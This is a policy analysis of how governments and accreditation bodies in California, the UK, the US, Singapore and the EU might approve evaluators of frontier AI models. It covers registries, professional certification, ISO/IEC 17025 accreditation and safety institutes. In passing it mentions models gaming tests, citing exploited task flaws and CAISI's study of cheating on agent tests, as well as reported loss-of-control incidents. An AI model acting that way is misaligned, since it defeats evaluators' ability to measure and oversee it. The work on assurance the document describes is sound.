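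AB 1405 doesn't affect audits required by another law that becomes operative before AB 1405's own "effective dates". If that phrase refers to the start of the ban in 2029, the Illinois audits are exempt, because the duty to have them done begins a year earlier. If it refers to the date on which AB 1405 itself becomes law, normally 1 January 2027, they are not exempt. The plural "dates" makes the first reading more likely. If the fee were modest, an auditor could avoid the question by registering anyway.

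### The ASSURE Act

Some analysts expected California to require the use of auditors once it had rules for them. The day after the signing, MLex (2026) quoted Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum predicting that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Miranda Bogen of CDT told CIO Dive that the California framework was a first step towards more audits being required or expected.

On 7 December 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, proposed the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, or AB 1. It would come closer to permanent supervision by placing evaluators inside large frontier developers. The state would assign these evaluators, whereas developers choose their own in Illinois and would still do so under the FRONTIER Act.

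The bill would also require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) argues that the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents largely because companies chose to report them. Evaluators working inside a company could notice incidents that its managers preferred not to disclose. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, and the state's emergency services office could issue orders to contain them.

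The strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Because this threshold is based on spending, it would avoid the gap that King found in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Illinois's revenue test has the same gap.

*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the evaluators as third parties, which suggests that outside organisations could supply them. Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't specify what qualifications evaluators would need, who would pay them, or whether the state would choose them from its designated IVOs. If the bill became law in 2027 and followed California's usual schedule, it would take effect on 1 January 2028. Unless it set a later date for the evaluators, the state might have to start assigning them before it had designated any IVOs.

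## The UK plan to build a profession first

While US legislators have mostly tried to approve organisations, the British government decided to start with the people who work in them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the plan in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025. "Assurance" is the British term for measuring and evaluating how trustworthy an AI system is and communicating the result. It includes bias audits of hiring software and attempts to break a frontier model's safeguards.

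### The problem of judging quality

The main problem the roadmap identifies is that buyers can't tell whether an assurance provider is any good. Some providers hold certificates, but the certificates' value is hard to judge, and none of them comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The technical standards that would define a good assessment are still in development.

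DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) also cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The report says this figure includes tools that only mention a problematic metric, so it probably overstates how many rely on one.

The same 2024 paper estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and contributing £1.01 billion in gross value added. It projected that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at the rate of the previous five years. The roadmap raised that forecast to £18.8 billion if the barriers to widespread AI adoption are lowered.

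Independent evaluators make up only a small part of this market. Of the 524 firms, 225 are AI developers and just 84 specialise in assurance, mainly for customers in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. When DSIT asked businesses which kinds of assurance they knew, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red teaming, which is much of what frontier evaluators do.

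### The three options

DSIT compared three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms.

For individuals, DSIT distinguishes certification, through which people develop their knowledge of a subject, from registration, which assesses the skills they already have against a professional standard. Its model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard of competence and commitment for the whole field and recognises specialisms within it. A similar scheme for AI assurance could let firms show customers that their staff were qualified and give newcomers a clearer route into the work. However, it would need courses and qualifications that are still scarce, and it would be hard to separate AI assurance from data science and cybersecurity. DSIT therefore thought it might be premature to set up a regulator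 for the profession.

Under process certification, a firm would get a quality mark for a specific method, such as its procedure for testing a model's performance. Customers would know more about what they were buying, and a certificate based on international standards could help British firms sell abroad. But certification can be slow and expensive. DSIT points to the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for security products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost deterred many firms. Assurers also combine methods differently for each client, so a certificate for one method might cover only part of the job.

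DSIT also worried that certifying a method could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make the method harder to update. Being able to update a method matters particularly for frontier models, because a test that took a year to certify might be too easy for the latest models by the time it was approved.

Accreditation would give a firm a mark of credibility that foreign customers might also recognise. But DSIT found too few suitable standards for UKAS to use, and thought it would be hard to write general requirements for such varied services.

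DSIT put individuals first because it judged the market too immature for the other two options. This reasoning isn't entirely convincing, since certifying AI auditors also requires some agreement on what a good audit involves. But it requires less agreement, because an examiner can check whether someone understands statistics, the law and conflicts of interest before experts have settled on the best test for a given risk.

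The accountancy profession thinks some of the missing standards already exist. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales says assurers can apply ISAE 3000, a general international standard for assurance work, to AI, but accepts that it may not be sufficient. The standard would help an auditor plan a compliance review and report the findings, but it wouldn't explain how to elicit a model's full abilities.

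### Why certify people at all

Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, argues for professionalising the AI industry by comparing it with older professions. In a speech reported in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* (O'Sullivan, 2026), Logan argued that society makes doctors train for years and answer to a regulator because bad medical judgement can ruin lives. Lawyers and engineers have similar obligations. Besides having technical skill, professionals must sometimes challenge a decision "even if doing so is awkward".

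That duty could be valuable in an evaluator. Someone who could lose their registration has a personal reason not to sign a report that a client or manager has weakened. Evaluators would also keep the duty when they changed employers. But in medicine, a separate regulator inspects hospitals, so patients don't rely on doctors' registration alone.

The shortage of training is another reason to start with people. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, studied the skills AI auditors need. They found that all auditors need to understand risks, regulation and their sector, while those doing technical assessments also need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. "There's no university course for this," a practitioner says in ICAEW's *Where will AI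 assurance skills come from*. An agreed list of skills would give training providers something to teach and help small firms decide whom to hire.

Agreeing on that list may be difficult. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, including some with experience of evaluating models. The interviewees agreed that assurers need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but not on how much of each they need or how to apply it. They also disagreed about who should award certificates, and some doubted that certification would make assurers' work consistent enough to be more effective.

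Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet" and recommend modular tracks that would let people add specialist credentials. Fifteen interviews can't show how common each view is, but they suggest that a single certificate for all AI assurance would be a mistake.

### What exists by late 2026

The government has set up two organisations but has not yet produced a profession.

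| Promised in September 2025 | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| A consortium to develop the profession | Launched in June 2026 for an initial period of one year |
| A voluntary code of ethics | In preparation |
| A skills and competencies framework | In preparation |
| A map of the information assurers need from clients | In preparation |
| An £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, opening in spring 2026 | A new measurement centre is under way; in September, techUK was still discussing priorities for the fund "as it opens for applications" |

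BCS leads the consortium. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other core members as UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. The trade association techUK runs a separate group that represents industry.

The consortium has yet to decide how a person would qualify, including whether to use certification or registration. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* calls a professional register a "likely mechanism" for showing who follows the code. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), certification will probably begin with AI auditing, which techUK considers the most mature part of the market.

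BCS, the chair, has a stake in this question. It already wanted AI practitioners to be professionally registered, ideally with chartered status, and it says its recommendations feature throughout the roadmap. As a professional body, it could also gain members and income from a register. UKAS is also on the consortium, though, so accreditation has an informed advocate there.

techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a meeting in September, still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework and a professional body among the sector's problems. By 30 November, according to Buckley (2026), in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, delivery of the roadmap was "well underway". Since the consortium's first year runs until about June 2027 and certification is meant to come after that, nobody is likely to hold the new credential before the first Illinois audits become due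 in 2028.

Other organisations are not waiting for the British framework. On 30 September, IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, published its own framework of AI governance roles and skills, which Casovan introduces in *AI Governance Skills Framework*. If the British framework differs much from IAPP's, employers will have to choose between competing descriptions of the same job.

### The measurement centre and the AI Security Institute

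The Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, the UK's national measurement institute, is the part of the plan most relevant to frontier models. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice, gives NPL £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026. The work includes research on evaluating AI systems, "with a focus on highly capable AI systems", and help for companies developing new assurance tools. At its official launch in November, the centre also promised to work on quantifying uncertainty and making tests repeatable (NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*).

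This would help customers work out why two well-qualified evaluators got different results from the same model. The model may have behaved differently, or one of the tests may have been faulty, and certificates can't show which. The contract's performance indicators, however, count research outputs, projects and events, with a minimum of three for each. They don't measure whether any evaluator's results become more reliable.

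The centre may also have used up most of the innovation fund. NPL calls it a "cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the £11 million. If the whole contract comes out of that sum, about £500,000 is left for other innovators, before counting tax. They could still benefit indirectly, since the centre has mentioned future funding opportunities of its own.

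The AI Security Institute has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of government, but it has only a supporting role in building the profession. techUK says the institute and NPL anchor the work on innovation and measurement, although neither the institute nor any private organisation that specialises in frontier evaluation is a core member of the consortium. Some of these private organisations may take part as observers or through the industry group, but the core members will need specialists' help to describe what a frontier evaluator should know.

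A government reorganisation has made that cooperation less certain. The institute and the assurance team both belonged to DSIT until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to *Machinery of Government changes*. The business department now has a lead official for policy on AI adoption across the economy, which is the roadmap's main purpose.

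### Whether a certificate suits frontier evaluation

DSIT wrote the roadmap for the whole assurance market, so it would be unfair to expect a complete scheme for frontier evaluators. DSIT also noted in it that the AI Security Institute concentrates on the security risks of advanced AI. But a buyer could still mistake a general certificate for proof that the holder can test a frontier model.

Starting with AI auditing increases that risk. An auditor might earn the certificate by showing a good understanding of governance, law and bias testing. That knowledge would help the auditor check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but it wouldn't show that they could find a dangerous cyber ability that appears only after long and skilful prompting.

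Much of an evaluation's quality depends on the evaluator's access to the model, time and computing power, which even a well-designed certificate in frontier testing would not cover. Suppose two people hold the same certificate. One works for an organisation that has early access to an unreleased model, a version of it with fewer safeguards, and enough computing power for long tests. The other's employer can only query the public version for a week. The second person might do excellent work and still miss an ability that the first would find.

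Computing power can matter as much as skill, as the British institute's cyber test showed. A certified evaluator would know to try a larger token budget, but the employer would have to pay for it. The employer also provides the secure systems that contain a model and protect a developer's secrets, so someone would have to inspect the employer as well as certify the evaluator.

The roadmap addresses access separately from certification. DSIT found in 2024 that outside assurers can't develop suitable tools without access to models, which may help explain why developers are the largest group of suppliers. The consortium's information map is meant to set out what each kind of assessment requires, from documents alone to the inner workings of a system. It could help an evaluator argue for better access, but a developer could still refuse. DSIT promised only to explore ways of putting the resulting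 guidelines into practice. The roadmap also mentions a pilot of secure enclaves (protected computing environments for evaluating AI) by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. These enclaves could make developers more willing to share sensitive material.

The best defence of the British approach is that every scheme for approving organisations depends on finding skilled people. The FRONTIER Act and the California and Illinois laws all call for technical expertise but include no criteria for recognising it. A good skills framework could give officials those criteria, and Brundage and colleagues already propose that certified staff count towards an audit organisation's accreditation.

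That is a good reason to work on skills early, but not to delay checks on organisations until a profession exists. The consortium could make its work more useful for frontier models by adding a specialist track, as the Cyber Security Council does for parts of its field. It could ask experienced frontier testers to help write the track.

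## Using existing accreditation bodies

The British plan starts with individuals, but UKAS already examines organisations in the UK, checking whether laboratories, inspectors and certifiers are competent and impartial. ANAB and A2LA do similar work in the United States. Governments could ask these bodies to accredit frontier evaluators instead of opening a licensing office. The Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, prefers this approach.

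### The case for existing bodies

Accreditation bodies have examined many organisations. *我国认证认可检验检测2025年度统计数据发布* (李, 2026) reports official figures for 2025, which show that the Chinese body CNAS had accredited 21,189 laboratories and 1,202 inspection bodies. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would have six months to create a procedure for approving evaluators, whereas accreditation bodies already have one, along with long experience of applicants who are less competent than their paperwork suggests.

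Accreditation bodies also apply impartiality rules that go further than some of the new laws. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for organisations that certify companies' management of AI, bars a certifier from advising the same client on its management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, quotes the rule. A certifier would therefore risk its accreditation by assessing controls it had helped design, which neither the White House accord nor the Illinois law expressly forbids.

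Accreditation can also be useful abroad. According to PECB (2026), a company that certifies professionals, UKAS belongs to an international arrangement through which other countries recognise certificates from the organisations it accredits. IAS, another accreditation body, describes similar recognition for laboratories' test reports in *Testing Laboratories Accreditation*. Frontier developers sell the same models in many countries, so an evaluator would save a lot of work if one accreditation satisfied officials and customers in most of them. A country could still insist on its own approval.

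Accrediting evaluators doesn't require a new agency. The British government appoints the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which operates independently, and applicants pay accreditation bodies for their assessments. But UKAS doesn't regulate, police or write standards, so someone else would have to decide what counts as a good test of a frontier model.

### How an evaluator would get accredited

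An evaluator that wanted accreditation for its automated tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks would apply under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. It would first have to agree on a scope with the accreditation body.

A scope is usually very specific. CNAS's *ISO/IEC 17025 认可证书* (2026), the certificate of a testing laboratory at Donghua University in Shanghai, is 89 pages long. Each row names an object, the property to measure and the method. The first row covers the yellowness of plastics used in spectacles. A row for an AI evaluator might name language models as the object, the success rate on a set of hacking tasks as the property, and a numbered version of the evaluator's written procedure as the method. The procedure would need to specify the token budget, which can change the result.

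The accreditation would cover only the activities listed in its scope. The certificate of Fraunhofer IWES (2025), a German wind-energy institute, limits its accreditation to the activities in an annex. The Polish Centre for Accreditation's *Accreditation Certificate of Testing Laboratory* (2025) confirms that laboratories at a Polish AI and cybersecurity institute meet ISO/IEC 17025, but it leaves the list of accredited activities to a separate document. A customer who saw only this certificate might wrongly assume that the accreditation covered tests of AI models.

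Next, assessors would review the evaluator's documents. KOLAS, Korea's accreditation body, examines both a laboratory's management system and its technical competence, according to its *Testing Laboratories*. This evaluator's management documents would include its rules on conflicts of interest, staff training and record keeping, and its technical documents would include evidence that its method works. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory use a method it developed itself if it validates the method, which means showing that the method suits its purpose. The evaluator would have to show, for example, that models can't pass its tasks by exploiting flaws like those that inflated METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4.

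The assessors would then watch the evaluator at work. A2LA describes assessors watching laboratory staff run a test or a mock inspection and questioning them about the quality system. The evaluator could demonstrate its cyber test on a model that anyone can download, so no developer would have to show the assessors an unreleased one. But the assessors would also need to check how the evaluator protects unreleased models, perhaps by inspecting its systems and the records of earlier work.

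Assessors usually find faults. They might notice that two employees counted partial successes differently, which would make the results unreliable. The evaluator would have to find the cause, correct it and send proof, and a serious fault could require another visit. People who took no part in the assessment would then decide whether to grant accreditation.

After granting accreditation, KOLAS plans surveillance and reassessment each year, and it has procedures for suspending and withdrawing accreditation. The evaluator would eventually have to renew. The Donghua certificate lasts nearly four years, longer than the time since ChatGPT's first successors appeared. The *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a separate scheme run by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation for firms that test generative AI applications, limits accreditation to 12 months. Yearly renewal seems more sensible for frontier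 evaluators too, unless surveillance visits are frequent and thorough.

### Which standard fits which job

Accreditation bodies use different standards for different kinds of work. *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, from the French accreditation body Cofrac, lists such standards. The table applies four of these standards to evaluators of frontier AI models.

| Evaluator's work | Standard | What accreditation would examine |
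|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's capabilities or safeguards by a repeatable method | ISO/IEC 17025, for testing laboratories | Whether the evaluator can carry out the named tests and report valid results |
| Examining safeguards or security and judging them against requirements | ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies | Whether its inspectors have the knowledge and independence to make that judgement |
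| Auditing a developer's AI management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006, for certifiers | Whether its auditors can judge how a company governs its AI |
| Checking whether a developer's claims hold up | ISO/IEC 17029, for validation and verification bodies | Whether it can gather and weigh evidence for a stated claim |

These standards are very general. A2LA, for example, uses ISO/IEC 17025 to accredit laboratories that test putting greens. A new field can therefore use the standards without waiting for its own, but the accreditation body must work out what each requirement means for a frontier model. A European technical report, described in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, gives accreditation bodies some guidance on applying the standards to AI.

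Safeguard testing could count as either laboratory testing or inspection. An evaluator that runs a fixed set of attacks and counts how many succeed works like a laboratory. An expert who spends two weeks inventing new attacks and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough works more like an inspector. Treating a security assessment as an inspection has a precedent, since A2LA already uses ISO/IEC 17020 for the firms that assess cloud services for FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme.

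ISO/IEC 17029 would suit much of a compliance review. For example, a developer might claim that it ran every test in its framework before releasing a model, and a verifier would look for proof. It would be harder to judge whether the framework was demanding enough, because the verifier would have no agreed standard to use, and accreditation wouldn't provide one.

A company-wide audit of the sort Brundage and colleagues propose would probably need several accreditations. One firm could hold them all, or a lead auditor could hire specialists who each hold one.

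### Why certifying a company's management doesn't show an ability to test its models

Accreditation bodies working on AI today most often accredit certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation governs its development and use of AI. UKAS examines the certifier, and the certifier examines a developer's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records. None of them has to test the model, though a customer could easily assume the accreditation covers more than it does.

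If a developer's own procedures require a biology test before every release, the auditor would check that staff ran the test, that the right manager saw the result, and that the company acted on it. All the paperwork could be in order even if the testers had put too little effort into elicitation and missed a dangerous ability.

NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) requires certifiers to define the technical, legal and regulatory knowledge their staff need, and to calculate audit time according to whether the client produces, develops, provides or uses AI. The criteria don't require auditors to test models. They also don't divide accreditation by sector, so the same accreditation covers a certifier that audits frontier developers and one that has only audited banks that use chatbots.

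Such a certifier could still help with the Illinois audits, since it has experience examining internal controls and senior staff's authority. It would need to learn the developer's framework and bring in other specialists to judge the tests.

### What accreditation bodies offer by late 2026

UKAS was developing accreditation for AI management-system certifiers by July 2024, according to BMTA, a British association for measurement and testing. UKAS granted the first accreditation to BSI, the British Standards Institution, which BSI (2025) announced on 17 November 2025. Two months earlier, UKAS had listed BSI and Desai's company, Schellman, among seven certifiers close to finishing the accreditation process. Another 12 were working on their applications.

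The Singapore Accreditation Council opened a similar programme in February 2025 (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*). In the United States, ANAB offers accreditation to management-system certifiers and to organisations that certify individuals (*Artificial Intelligence*). A2LA said in 2024 that it was "closely monitoring" AI regulation, but its list of programmes still doesn't include one for AI.

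UKAS has also moved into professional certification, accrediting PECB in August 2026 to certify people who set up or audit AI management systems. This partly fills the gap in accredited certificates that DSIT found a year earlier. But the certification covers the same kind of audit, so a PECB-certified auditor may never have tested a model.

The nearest examples of accredited work on AI products come from biometrics. In March 2026, the Dutch accreditation body accredited DEKRA (2026), a testing and certification company, to assess systems under the EU AI Act that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or sort them by physical or behavioural traits. BSI received temporary accreditation for the same work that month. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that the French accreditation body also accredited a biometrics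 laboratory under the testing standard.

These cases show that accreditation bodies can handle products that use AI. A face-recognition system has a defined task, so a laboratory can count how often it identifies the wrong person. But a frontier evaluator often looks for abilities the developer never intended, and a failure to find one may only mean that the evaluator didn't look hard enough.

Some organisations already sell tests of language models. Singal (2026) reported in October, in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, that BSI had launched a scheme covering language models' performance. BSI offers to test a customer's adapted model for quality, safety and fitness for purpose. It describes its biometric service as accredited, but not its language-model tests.

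The scheme closest to safeguard testing is outside the national accreditation system. In August, CREST, a nonprofit industry body for cybersecurity firms, launched an accreditation for security testing of generative AI systems. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CREST will examine applicants' technical expertise, methods, staff, tools and the evidence behind their conclusions. Firms must also hold, or apply for, its accreditation for penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems with permission. The scheme covers the model and its tools, data sources and connected software. A firm that passed might be well qualified to attack a developer's safeguards, but not to measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

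No accreditation body appears to have accredited an organisation for frontier model evaluation. None of the programmes described above covers it, and no accreditation body has announced one that does. There may be an unpublicised case, since national registers list thousands of laboratories. It may be most likely in China, which has had a national standard for testing large models since February 2025. But the measures in the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025) cover how well a model understands and generates material, not how much harm it could do.

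### What the bodies lack, and how they could get it

UKAS had to set up a technical advisory committee and hire outside specialists to assess certifiers of management systems, and it was still asking for more experts in September 2025. It would have more trouble finding assessors for frontier evaluators, because most people who understand the work are employed by the applicants, their competitors or the developers. An assessor from a competitor might learn the applicant's methods or have a reason to fail it, and one from a developer would be judging an organisation that could later test that developer's models.

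Accreditation bodies could borrow experts from government institutes, which have tested frontier models and don't compete for contracts with the evaluators being assessed. The borrowed expert would advise on the tests while the accreditation body's own assessor handled the rest of the assessment. The body might still accept whatever the expert told it, as the American aviation regulator relied on Boeing. Using two experts from different institutions would make that less likely.

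**Agreed test methods.** In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI that would cover benchmarking and red teaming. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard for this purpose. An earlier document in the same series, an overview of AI testing, took more than five years, according to ETRI, the Korean research institute that led the work. At that pace, the new standard would arrive in 2031.

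Accreditation doesn't have to wait for standard test methods, because ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to use methods it has developed and validated itself. But two evaluators could then both be accredited for "cyber capability" and get quite different results from the same model. Other fields deal with such differences through proficiency testing and estimates of measurement uncertainty. Until frontier evaluators can do the same, each scope of accreditation should name the exact method, so that customers don't treat the results as interchangeable.

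DSIT suggested a more modest first step in its 2025 roadmap. An accredited certifier could check an assurance firm's management system to establish that the firm delivers a consistent service. This is possible now and could catch poor record keeping or careless handling of conflicts of interest. However, an evaluator that consistently used a bad test would still pass.

**Secure handling of results.** Assessors would need to see the evaluator's tasks, the model's answers and sometimes a working attack on the model's safeguards. Leaked details of a biology test could help someone misuse a model, and a developer that obtained the tasks could train its model to pass them. Developers' contracts may also forbid evaluators to show this material to others, so accreditation could require developers to change those contracts.

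A2LA has experience with related problems because it runs accreditation programmes for FedRAMP assessors and for laboratories that test for chemical and biological threat agents. An accreditation body could use assessors with security clearance and let them read sensitive files only on the evaluator's premises. The public scope of accreditation could name the type of test without listing the tasks, and staff could demonstrate the procedure on harmless questions of similar difficulty. None of these measures would fully replace seeing a real test, so at least one cleared assessor should observe one.

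ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, and UKAS granted its first accreditation for the standard almost two years later. Some of that time went into building the programme, so accreditation should take less time for later applicants. Even a year would be slow for frontier models, because tests for them go out of date quickly.

Temporary accreditation, which BSI received for biometrics, may be one way to start sooner. Another is to explain how existing requirements apply. UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) does this for organisations that use AI in their own assessments, and adds no new requirements. An evaluator that used one model to grade another's answers would therefore have to meet the existing rules on reliable methods and competent staff.

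A flexible scope would help most once an evaluator had its accreditation. Under an ordinary scope, a laboratory needs approval for each new method. A flexible scope covers a type of test and the laboratory's process for changing it, so the laboratory can update the test itself and assessors review the change later. Accreditation bodies already allow this in some other fields. Our cyber evaluator could replace tasks that had become too easy without waiting for an assessor to visit, but it would still need approval to start running biology tests.

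This puts more trust in the evaluator where its work is hardest to check. An accreditation body should probably grant a fixed scope first and extend it only after watching the evaluator revise a test well. UKAS could try this with a few evaluators, as it did with certifiers in its management-system pilot, and start with automated tests on downloadable models. Assessors could repeat those tests, which they couldn't easily do with an expert's two-week attempt to break a developer's safeguards.

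## Safety institutes and government AI bodies as accreditors

Accreditation bodies know how to examine a laboratory but employ few people who understand frontier models. Government AI institutes have such staff because they test the models themselves, so a government could ask the institutes to approve evaluators. Their experience matters because an assessor without it can check that an evaluator follows its written procedure but can't judge whether the procedure is any good.

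The AI Security Institute's 2024 account of its methods suggests what such a tester would look for. The institute keeps the tasks it uses to draw out a model's abilities separate from the tasks it scores, because tuning its methods on the scored tasks would inflate the scores. When it uses one model to grade another's answers, it calibrates the grades against those of human experts. It also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

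Government testers can also use secret information. The institute designs its tests around specific routes to harm, and identifying those routes often requires sensitive details about methods and the people who might use them. A private evaluator may not know that its biology test omits the most important step, and an ordinary accreditation body wouldn't know either. An institute with the right clearances could spot the gap, but it might be unable to tell the applicant what was missing, which would make a refusal hard to appeal.

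Institutes also have working relationships with developers. If a developer agreed, an institute could let an applicant test an unreleased model that the institute's staff had already examined.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute is the stronger of the two main candidates. By 2024, it had published results for four language models from major companies. It also wrote Inspect, free software for running evaluations. If an applicant built its tests in Inspect, the institute could rerun them on a downloadable model fairly easily.

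The UK AI Security Institute informs governments about the safety of frontier systems. When the British government founded it in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator, and the institute got early access to models by cooperating with companies. That access can be brief. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill for access might hesitate to approve an evaluator those developers disliked.

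The institute doesn't appear to have taken a public position on approving evaluators. In 2024, it argued that the science would benefit from more organisations attempting rigorous evaluations with different approaches. If it later judged those organisations by its own methods, it could discourage that variety.

### The US centre

The US centre, CAISI, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's page on the centre, it signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leads unclassified tests of AI capabilities that could threaten national security. The page lists no role in approving evaluators. CAISSI could get classified knowledge from the defence and intelligence agencies it works with, but relying on them would make it less self-sufficient as an accreditor.

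The centre has relevant experience. In 2026, it evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. NIST lists an agreement under which the centre supports evaluating AI during federal procurement. The centre has also studied how models cheat on tests of AI agents, which any good evaluator has to detect.

CAISI's most useful contribution may be written guidance. Early in 2026, NIST asked for comments on CAISI's draft practices for automated benchmark tests, written partly for technical staff at third-party evaluators. An accreditation body could turn such guidance into criteria without giving CAISI any say over individual applicants. But the draft covers only automated benchmarks, so it would be little help in judging evaluators who break safeguards by hand.

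CAISSI is also poorly equipped to take on more work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director arrived in April and lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

### Singapore's accreditation programme

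Singapore already accredits AI testers through its AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP). The programme is run by the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Singapore's safety institute doesn't make the accreditation decisions. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reported in May that the programme would start in the third quarter, but it launched on 14 October.

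AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) names the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Each one is accredited for specific testing skills, and IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that accreditation doesn't mean a firm can test every type of AI system.

Applicants to the AI Verify Foundation must sell a testing service, not just a software tool. The foundation checks the tests a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity to deliver, and whether its declared business matches what it can do. The foundation charges no fee, so a small specialist doesn't face the cost that California's registry might impose. But applicants must commit to doing business in Singapore, which has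 nothing to do with competence and could exclude a foreign evaluator with more relevant experience.

AI TAP covers applications, such as a bank's chatbot, and doesn't assess whether a firm can test a frontier model for catastrophic risks. Some of the skills overlap. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes testers who try to get round a product's safeguards before its release, much as safeguard testers do with frontier models. But the programme excludes emergent risks, meaning new dangers outside the agreed test, which frontier evaluators spend much of their time looking for. The published criteria also don't require a firm to show that it can elicit dangerous biological capabilities from a model or contain a model during a cyber test.

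Singapore has an AI Safety Institute that tests models for safety risks. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that the institute helped develop IMDA's new kit for testing agents. Singapore has kept accreditation separate from the institute, its main body for testing models, but the institute can still share what it knows with testers through published guidance.

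The programme granted its first accreditations only five months after it was announced, but the foundation's earlier project, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, had already tested 30 applications from 14 sectors. A scheme for frontier evaluators would start with far fewer cases. It is too early to know whether Singapore's accredited firms find more faults than other firms do.

The foundation has its own conflict of interest. It wants to build up the testing industry and offers accredited firms introductions to customers, so removing a firm from the list would undercut its own promotion. Its criteria may also spread abroad, because Singapore's proposed international standard for testing generative AI builds on the same starter kit, according to EnterpriseSG.

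### The European Union's rules

The European Union relies on developers to choose qualified evaluators and lets the European Commission intervene if it needs its own evidence. The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply.

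Under the Code, a developer must have independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test such a model. It can skip the external testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, for example through a public call.

The Code counts evaluators as qualified if they:

- have significant expertise in the risk in question, and the skill and experience to evaluate models
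- have suitable information security
- agree to protect any confidential business information they need to see.

The developer makes this judgement first, then explains its choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can question a poor choice, but it doesn't approve evaluators in advance or keep a list of them. "Significant" expertise is nearly as vague as the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code is also vague about the "appropriate" access that evaluators should get.

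The AI Office can judge an evaluator in relation to a particular model and risk, which suits a field where tests change quickly. But evaluators can't prove their competence once and rely on that with every developer. When the AI Office rejects a developer's choice of evaluator, other developers can't learn from the decision unless it publishes its reasons.

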